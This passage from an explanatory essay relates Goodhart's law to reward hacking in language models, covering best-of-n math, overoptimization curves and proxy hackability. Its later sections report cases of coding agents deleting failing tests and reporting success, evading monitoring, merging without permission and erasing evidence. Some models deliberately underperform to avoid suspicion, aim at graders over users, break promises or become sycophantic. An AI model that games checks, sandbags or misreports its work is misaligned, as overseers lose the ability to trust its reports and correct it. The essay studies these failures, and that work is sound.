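The *extremal* form, in which a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme scores, is less predictable. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The payroll firm's engineers might notice that two-page reports are valid more often than two-line ones, but a 60-page report is probably unedited output from a scanner. A reward model that has learned from answers of normal length that longer ones are better can similarly overrate very long ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

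A *causal* failure happens when someone raises the measure without changing the true value, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. Suppose the payroll firm notices that the most reliable reports suggest a fix, so it requires every report to include one. People who understand a flaw can often suggest how to repair it, but adding a suggestion doesn't make an imaginary flaw real. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. Gao and colleagues offer one in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model favours length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Length can therefore cause either an extremal or a causal failure, depending on why it was correlated with quality.

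In the *adversarial* form, somebody with different aims exploits the measure, as when would-be professional players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the payer's own incentive gives people those aims. The rat-catchers of Hanoi fit this description. Garrabrant's AI example is a system that does what people want only until it has enough power to do something else. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

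### Choosing the best of 100 answers

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select or train for a high score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. Raising *n* increases the pressure without changing the model.

Suppose an answer's score equals its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.77.

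| Answers sampled | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Value if you could choose by value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score overstates the value by more and more, but the value keeps rising. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions, which is that value accounts for a share of the winner's score equal to

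variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

If the error's standard deviation were 2, the share would fall from a half to a fifth. The best of 100 answers would score 5.61 but have a value of only 1.12.

In the first example, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all the answers, but only about 0.3 among the top 1% by score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that with normal distributions this correlation keeps falling towards zero as the cutoff rises. They call this case "benign" because the value keeps increasing, as it did in Baker's model of distorted pay. Picking the highest score is still the right policy, even though the score has become a poor guide to which of the top answers is best, as you would expect from Strathern's sentence.

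More pressure can also make the value fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. A good one, with a true acceptability of 0.9, and a mediocre one, at 0.6, each come up 49% of the time. A bad one, at 0.4, comes up only 2% of the time but has a superficial feature that the reward model rewards. The model scores the good answer 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64. The score looks informative in ordinary use because the bad answer is so rare, but best-of-*n* sampling makes the bad answer common.

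| Answers sampled | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

Sampling four answers gives the best result, and sampling 19 is slightly worse than not selecting at all, so someone who tested no more than four would have seen only improvement.

### When a few errors are enormous

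With normally distributed errors, the value of the chosen answer rises without limit as *n* grows. This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

An answer with a score of 6 could have a value of 3 and an error of 3, or a value of 0 and an error of 6. If value and error are both normally distributed, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely, because two fairly unusual draws are much more common than one extremely unusual draw. But suppose the value is still normal and the probability of a large error falls only with the cube of its size. An error of 6 is then only eight times rarer than an error of 3, while a value of 3 is still 90 times rarer than a value of 0, so the answer with no value is about 11 times as likely as the even split. With errors like these, the higher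 the score, the more likely it is to be all error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the error is independent of the value and has a heavy tail, and the value has a sufficiently lighter one. If you keep only answers that score above a threshold, then as you raise the threshold, their average value eventually sinks back to the average for all answers, even though their scores keep rising. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value rises indefinitely. They also showed that when errors have heavy tails, a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not rule out high scores without a gain in value.

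Best-of-*n* sampling is safer in this respect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-*n* avoids the severe failure that can occur in training with such a penalty, at least for one broad family of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones. Sampling more answers raises the top score only slowly.

It is unclear how often real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models on random text and on text written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would score unusually high and found only modest scores. These tests are indirect evidence because they measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues also think error and value are probably not independent in practice.

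If errors depend on value, selecting for high scores can lower the value even when the errors have a light tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which low-value answers tend to have the largest errors, so this selection drives the value towards its minimum. Making the error's tail lighter in their example makes the value fall faster. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a similar result for normal errors in *Whether or Where?* (2026). If errors vary most among the worst answers, picking the highest-scoring of a large enough number of answers does worse than picking at random.

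For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the trouble starts. Suppose that the scores of both kinds of answer follow normal distributions, that right answers score higher on average by *m*, and that wrong answers have a larger standard deviation by *s*. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

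*n* = exp(*m*² / 2*s*²).

If *m* is 1, that happens at about 260 answers when *s* is 0.3 and at about 270,000 when *s* is 0.2. A small difference in how consistently the reward model scores wrong answers can therefore determine whether anyone sees the problem.

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in real data, using 32 answers to each question and 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. Failures were rare and occurred only in code generation, though more samples might have revealed others. The researchers also point out that the usual accuracy tests for reward models are bad at finding these failures because they average over all answers. When software picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

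### Gao's curves

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of how true value changes as optimisation pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

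They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point using the KL divergence. This is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as the model favours answers that it used to give only rarely. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

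- for best-of-*n*, *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differed between the two methods and depended on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data for *n* up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where its predictions remained accurate.

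If ordinary independent error were the only problem, the gold score should have kept rising, as value did in the example with normal distributions. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to extremal failures, which happen when the model's answers no longer resemble those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold score fell less under heavy optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

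These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are small and old by today's standards. The gold model was also only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments can differ from what people really want, and their curves do not measure that difference.

Some newer methods train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of true value. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

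Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the gain at first grows in proportion to *d*. They treat optimisation as choosing among normally distributed values with limited information, and prove that the gain can be no larger than roughly

*σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(*pM*)).

Here *σ* is the spread of true values, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), further optimisation can't increase the gain, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best.

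More data postpones the problem only a little, because logarithms grow very slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log *M*, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and returns diminish quickly under either fit.

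The single peak in Gao's curves may not be universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a theorem that, under general conditions, the true value has at most one turning point as pressure increases. A less restrictive theorem by Gui and colleagues allows as many turning points as the relationship between an answer's rank by score and its value has. If that relationship has a single peak, you can safely stop increasing the pressure at the first sign of decline.

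### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is almost impossible to have a proxy that could never mislead, however hard a model optimised it. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another and the true value ranks them in the opposite order. By that standard, the payroll firm's count of accepted reports was hackable before any junk arrived, because twelve accepted flaws in a help page nobody visits count for more than one in the salary database but are worth far less.

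One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe. One set of clean rooms scores higher than another only if it includes more of the two counted rooms, and the kitchen can at most make up the difference in value to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

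The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a model may use any mixture of probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two treats all behaviour as equally good. Restricting the model to behaviour that scores nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. However, if there are only finitely many ways of behaving, other unhackable proxies always exist.

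The theorem covers small formal environments, but the stricter result is probably the more relevant one for language models, because they also choose their words by probabilities that training can vary continuously. That result shows only that a misleading comparison exists somewhere, and training may never reach it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it gives some very valuable behaviour a low score, and they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

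*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising a proxy that correlates with the true value leaves the model worse than it was at the start. In the example with three answers, the score is hackable under the strict definition because it ranks the bad answer above the good one. Average acceptability begins to decline after four samples but drops below its starting level only at 19, when hacking begins under the looser definition.

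*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an astronomical amount of information about what they want. If they limit the agent's capabilities enough, some proxies can still improve on the status quo, even when they contain little information. These results apply to an idealised agent that searches a huge space of outcomes for the highest score, so a model that training has only nudged towards high scores may behave quite differently.

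## What do language models do when a score is what training rewards?

A user once asked a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One test was failing, so the agent deleted it. It noted the deletion in its reasoning and added that most of the core functionality remained intact. In its summary to the user, it marked the integration tests as converted, with a green tick. Deleting the test removed it from the list of failures, so anyone who looked only at that list would have seen an improvement.

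*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes this session, one of 8,600 real sessions that a team at Transluce studied. Transluce makes software for inspecting AI agents. The team found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about as many. Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without permission, or claimed an approval that no reviewing agent had given. Others wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it. The sessions came from one public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

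The deleted test is a case of faked output, or manufacture, but the bounty comparison explains only part of it. A hunter who sends a false report hopes for a payment, whereas this agent was doing a user's job and had no score to gain. If it had a habit of getting rid of failures by any means, the habit probably came from training, where passing tests does earn a score. The session alone can't confirm that, because the agent could also have picked up the behaviour from the text language models learn from first, which people wrote and which includes over-cheerful progress reports.

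### Passing tests without solving the task

According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers train coding models mostly on tasks that include a copy of a project's code, a description of a problem, and a hidden set of tests. The model gets a reward if the tests pass. The result doesn't show how the model passed, so researchers who want to measure cheating have to build tasks in which a model can pass the tests without solving the problem.

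*SpecBench* (2026) holds back some of its tests. The visible tests check each feature of a program separately, while the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. For example, a gap of 5 points at 1,000 lines would grow to 33 points at 10,000 lines and 61 at 100,000.

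*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that is honestly trying to write good code will also leave more mistakes in a large program than in a small one, and many of them will appear only when somebody uses two features together. The gap was also wider for smaller models, as you would expect if lack of skill caused much of it. The benchmark is good evidence that passing the visible tests overstates how good the code is, but weaker evidence of cheating. It mostly shows low-value output, and the closest equivalent in a bounty programme is diversion, where effort goes to whatever the payer checks.

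*ImpossibleBench* (2025) sets programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model that passes must have cheated rather than made an honest mistake. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while one test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

Stronger models look better on one benchmark and worse on the other, and both results can be right. A stronger model is more likely to find an honest solution if one exists, which makes a trick less necessary. It is also better at finding a trick when there is no honest solution.

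*Coding or Cheating?* describes a problem that researchers found while building tasks for training and testing coding agents. They wanted hard tasks, so they ran each one repeatedly and measured how much the score varied. On the hard ones, leading models tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Models differed in how often they did this and how far they went, and some continued after recognising that they were in a sandboxed benchmark. The study concentrates on hard problems, so it doesn't show how often the same models cheat on ordinary work.

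Choosing training tasks by how much their scores vary could encourage cheating. With a score of 0 or 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts that pass, so it is highest when half of them pass. Such tasks are attractive for training because methods like GRPO get no training signal from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. But suppose honest attempts at a task never pass, and half of all attempts pass by finding the answer in the files. That task has the same variance as one that a model honestly solves half the time. A developer who selected it would be teaching the model to look for answers, much as Hanoi's bounty on rat tails paid people who cut the tails off live rats.

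### METR's evaluations

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent leading models were reward hacking. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* soon followed with a separate check of five models, using a scenario adapted from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and others based on work by Palisade, another research group. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, in agreement with METR's and Palisade's findings, and often did so after being told not to. OpenAI's older o1-preview came second, and three Claude models cheated less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five models, judged what counted as cheating, so the ranking of the Claude models is less reliable than o3's large lead.

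A year later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In Bugcrowd's view, some security firms similarly used thin reports to study its triage. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The rate covers only detected cheating, so comparisons between models also depend on how easy each model's cheating is to spot.

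Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two more cases from METR's work. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. An Anthropic agent used a loophole even though the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. METR's researchers saw no reason for alarm yet.

These are cases of exploitation and, where the model hid what it had done, of faking. They show that models can do these things and sometimes do, but not how often. A model that erases evidence in one test may have learned a narrow habit or something more general.

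### ChatGPT's flattering update

Scores can also come from sources other than tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

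*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company scores answers in training with several signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

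Two changes to a reward can together make training favour flattery even if neither would do so alone. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer totals 0.7 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. If *w* starts at 0.2 and each change adds 0.1, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together raise *w* to 0.4, and training begins to favour the flattering answer.

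OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results from users. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model against the same proxy that had helped to distort it. Kerr's insurance company had a similar problem when it counted complaints.

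This output had little value but earned a high score. Nothing suggests that the model faked its work or was aiming for high ratings. The comparison with bounty programmes fits loosely, since the raters approved of something the developer didn't want. But triage staff at least try to judge whether a report is true, while a thumbs-up may only mean that the user found the answer pleasant to read.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the flattery had increased. Measuring how much the thumbs signal contributed would require a model trained with all the other changes but without that signal, and the explanation doesn't describe one.

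### Exploiting a score and aiming at it

Reward hacking *exploits* a score. A model *aims* at the score when its behaviour depends on what it expects the grader (the program or model that scores it) to reward. A model can exploit a score without aiming at it. For example, a coding model might have a habit of marking difficult tests as ones to skip, because training once rewarded this. A model can also aim at the score without exploiting it. If the grader rewards exactly what the designers want, the model will behave perfectly, and nobody will be able to tell it from one that aims to be helpful.

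The sender's calculation for bug reports assumed that hunters aim at payment, because people usually know when they are working for money. Researchers have to find out whether a model is aiming at its score, and one place to look is its written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives an example from a checkpoint of o3 saved late in training. The user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward even ones, and the model explicitly set aside the user's request in its reasoning. The researchers chose such examples because they were striking. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of cases and took actions directed at the grader in 39–42%.

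So some of those actions came without any such reasoning. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) is more encouraging about written reasoning as evidence. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. But a model may not need written reasoning to satisfy a grader's simple preference.

Researchers can also look for awareness of a grader in a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic altered the internal activity associated with graders in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. Højmark and colleagues cite both results. The Fable result is stronger evidence because it shows that the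 activity affected the model's behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues reasoned that if a model aims for a high score, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. They could have changed those beliefs by stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models sometimes treat such a statement as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted code in the style users preferred.

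So they changed the beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of documents about an imaginary world in which, say, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. One kind of document was a transcript of an invented staff meeting, at which a speaker explained that "Sam" regarded a style of quotation mark as a reflection of the company's core values. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how a model behaved, so the model couldn't simply copy an example. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The measurement is the difference

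rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them.

A positive difference means the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. Both preferences have to change together, because if the documents covered only the grader, a model aiming to please users might infer that users liked double quotes too.

The researchers first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may not have fully overcome it.

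They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3 without safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, the leadership or an invented European law. Choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

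Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers ran a version about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
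|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it, so a rate of 87% gives odds of about 6.7 to 1 and a rate of 9% gives about 0.1 to 1. Højmark and colleagues use log odds for the style results because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at nearly the 87% rate before it trained on the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. If a model's honesty depends this much on its beliefs about grading, it may stop being honest when it concludes that nobody is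 grading it.

This is the best evidence here that a model learned to aim for a high score. It is also the case in which a model most resembles a bounty hunter who reads a programme's rules and submits whatever the programme pays for. But hunters already want the money when they start, whereas o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training.

The evidence comes from one training run, on short and fairly simple tasks. The public o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. Retraining on documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, although this would explain the trend only if it affected later checkpoints more than earlier ones.

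In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method took a lot of adjustment, so the documents may not have worked well. The null result could also mean that Olmo isn't aiming at its score, or that o3's training had something that Olmo's lacked. One positive run can't show how common the effect is.

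### When cheating in training spreads

Training a model to exploit tests may also make it more inclined to follow a grader's preferences in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues tested both models by giving them a choice between two ways of writing a list in code. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that.

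Anthropic had reported a wider effect in a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in situations unlike those tasks. Højmark and colleagues explain such results by arguing that rewarding cheating pushes a model away from what its developers intend and makes the grader's approval a separate target. Reducing the conflict between what training rewards and what developers say they want can partly prevent the spread. This suggests that the effect depends on whether the model has learned the cheating as something its developers don't want.

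The study shows that cheating on tests can spread to other misconduct, but it doesn't establish that every model that cheats has a general aim of scoring well. The bounty comparison doesn't explain this spread. A bounty hunter who gets paid for a worthless report may well send another, but nobody would expect the payment to change how that person behaves in an unrelated job. Economic analyses of bounties treat people's aims as fixed and examine what they will do under different rules, whereas training can also change a model's aims.

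### Why varied training might favour aiming at the score

Researchers have begun to work out when training would make a model aim at the score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to aim at the score, but this hypothesis needs testing.

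A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it might. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a strategy's weight grows by 1% each round it helps. One trick works on a single kind of task and starts with a weight of 1. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task but starts with a weight of 0.01.

| Kinds of task | Final weight of each narrow trick | Final weight of aiming at the score |
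|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 21,000 | about 210 |
| 2 | about 145 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2.7 | about 210 |

With one kind of task, the trick keeps its hundredfold lead over the general strategy. With ten kinds, each has its own trick, which helps in only 100 of the 1,000 rounds, while the general strategy benefits from all of them and ends up far ahead.

The example leaves out an important alternative, doing the task as asked, which also works on every kind of task and probably starts out far more common than aiming at the score. Training on a variety of tasks favours both equally over narrow tricks. Aiming at the score does better than doing the task only where the grader rewards something other than what the designers wanted, so the number of faulty graders should matter as well as the variety of tasks.

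In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the boundary between training runs that produce reward-seeking and those that don't is close to a straight line when the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety of training has to grow by a roughly fixed multiple for reward-seeking to still emerge. The multiple depends on the model's assumptions and isn't an estimate for a real system.

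Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. The results on o3 can't test the prediction about task variety, because they follow a single training run without comparing it with one that used fewer kinds of task. Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on several training set-ups and propose using its measurements to test such arguments. The decisive experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, one on more kinds of task than the other, with equal computing and equally good graders, and then measure each model's aim directly.

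### Are the tasks badly specified?

Some of this behaviour may be due more to the tasks than to the models. The Texarkana contractors argued that they had delivered the scores everyone agreed on, and the same defence could apply to a model. When a test contradicts the written instructions, as in the 2 + 2 example, the test might be the better guide to what the user wants, because programmers often correct a test and forget to update the description. If so, some of what *ImpossibleBench* counts as cheating is a reasonable response to contradictory instructions.

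Clear instructions don't always end the cheating, although the simplest form of this explanation predicts that they will. o3 often cheated after being told not to, as did the Anthropic agent that METR tested. A vague request also doesn't explain why an agent would erase evidence, or why it would disable a test after writing that it shouldn't. Anthropic documented another case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

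Two newer benchmarks test this more systematically. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks and runs seven agents under two prompts, one of which asks for a high score without mentioning validity. The files include the correct answers, but the rules allow agents to use them only through the official scoring program. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable loopholes into command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole. Varying the prompt tests whether a warning also works against tricks its writer didn't foresee. Neither benchmark relies on a person or another model to decide afterwards whether an agent cheated.

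Seeing others' shortcuts accepted may affect an agent's behaviour more than the wording of its instructions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, with 20,111 submissions from agents running on six models. The programming tasks included a defective test, which the instructions told agents not to bypass but allowed them to report. In one experiment, 94% of agents that had seen a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those whose shared records contained only legitimate work.

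The task was equally defective for both groups, so the defect alone can't explain the difference. The agents may have inferred from the accepted shortcut that the rule wasn't serious, much as new employees at Kerr's insurance company learned to pay out when in doubt. Bug hunters similarly learn from published reports what a programme will pay for. But acceptance wasn't essential, since 59 of 172 agents in another experiment broke the rules even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution. The agents were also responding to what they had just read, and the experiments don't show that they had a lasting aim.

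Most of Vaid's experiments began with a planted violation, so they measure how cheating spreads more than how often it starts. In groups of 256 agents, rule-breaking grew from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and warnings from agents that followed the rules limited it. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

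A more persuasive version of the rival reading is that the fault lies in training. If a developer leaves answers where a model can find them and rewards it for using them, the model learns to look for answers, and may keep looking after someone tells it not to. Although a bad specification caused the behaviour, the model has now learned it, so rewriting the user's request may not remove it. This also fits what Højmark and colleagues found. The task and its instructions were the same for both copies of the late checkpoint, so a badly written task can't explain why one copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. Faulty graders earlier in the run might explain how the model came to depend on the grader.

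*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers could have achieved this by fixing exploitable training tasks or by penalising the cheating they detected. Fixing the tasks would remove a reason for the model to learn to cheat. Penalties might do the same, but they would also reduce cheating by a model that optimises for its score, as long as it predicts that the grader will catch the cheating.

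## Do the remedies used in bounties work on models?

Some bounty remedies have no counterpart in training. Bans and identity checks are aimed at people who come back under a new name, whereas a training run has a single model and no accounts. Deposits, proof requirements and caps do have close equivalents, and some of their drawbacks disappear. Nobody has to collect or refund a deposit, and strict rules can't drive participants to another company.

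### Penalties for wrong answers

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this partly on grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing a birthday correctly would average 0.05 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better however small the chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

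They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9.

This is the deposit rule for bug reports, under which a hunter sends a report only if *p* > (*c* + *D*) / (*R* + *D*). On the test, a right answer earns one point, so *R* is 1, and answering itself carries no deduction, so *c* is 0. The threshold is then *D*/(1 + *D*), which equals *t* when the penalty *D* is *t*/(1 − *t*).

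Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that a test can create the same incentive by awarding *t* points for abstaining. A bounty programme couldn't do that, because anybody could collect money for not sending reports. A test avoids this problem because it has a fixed number of questions.

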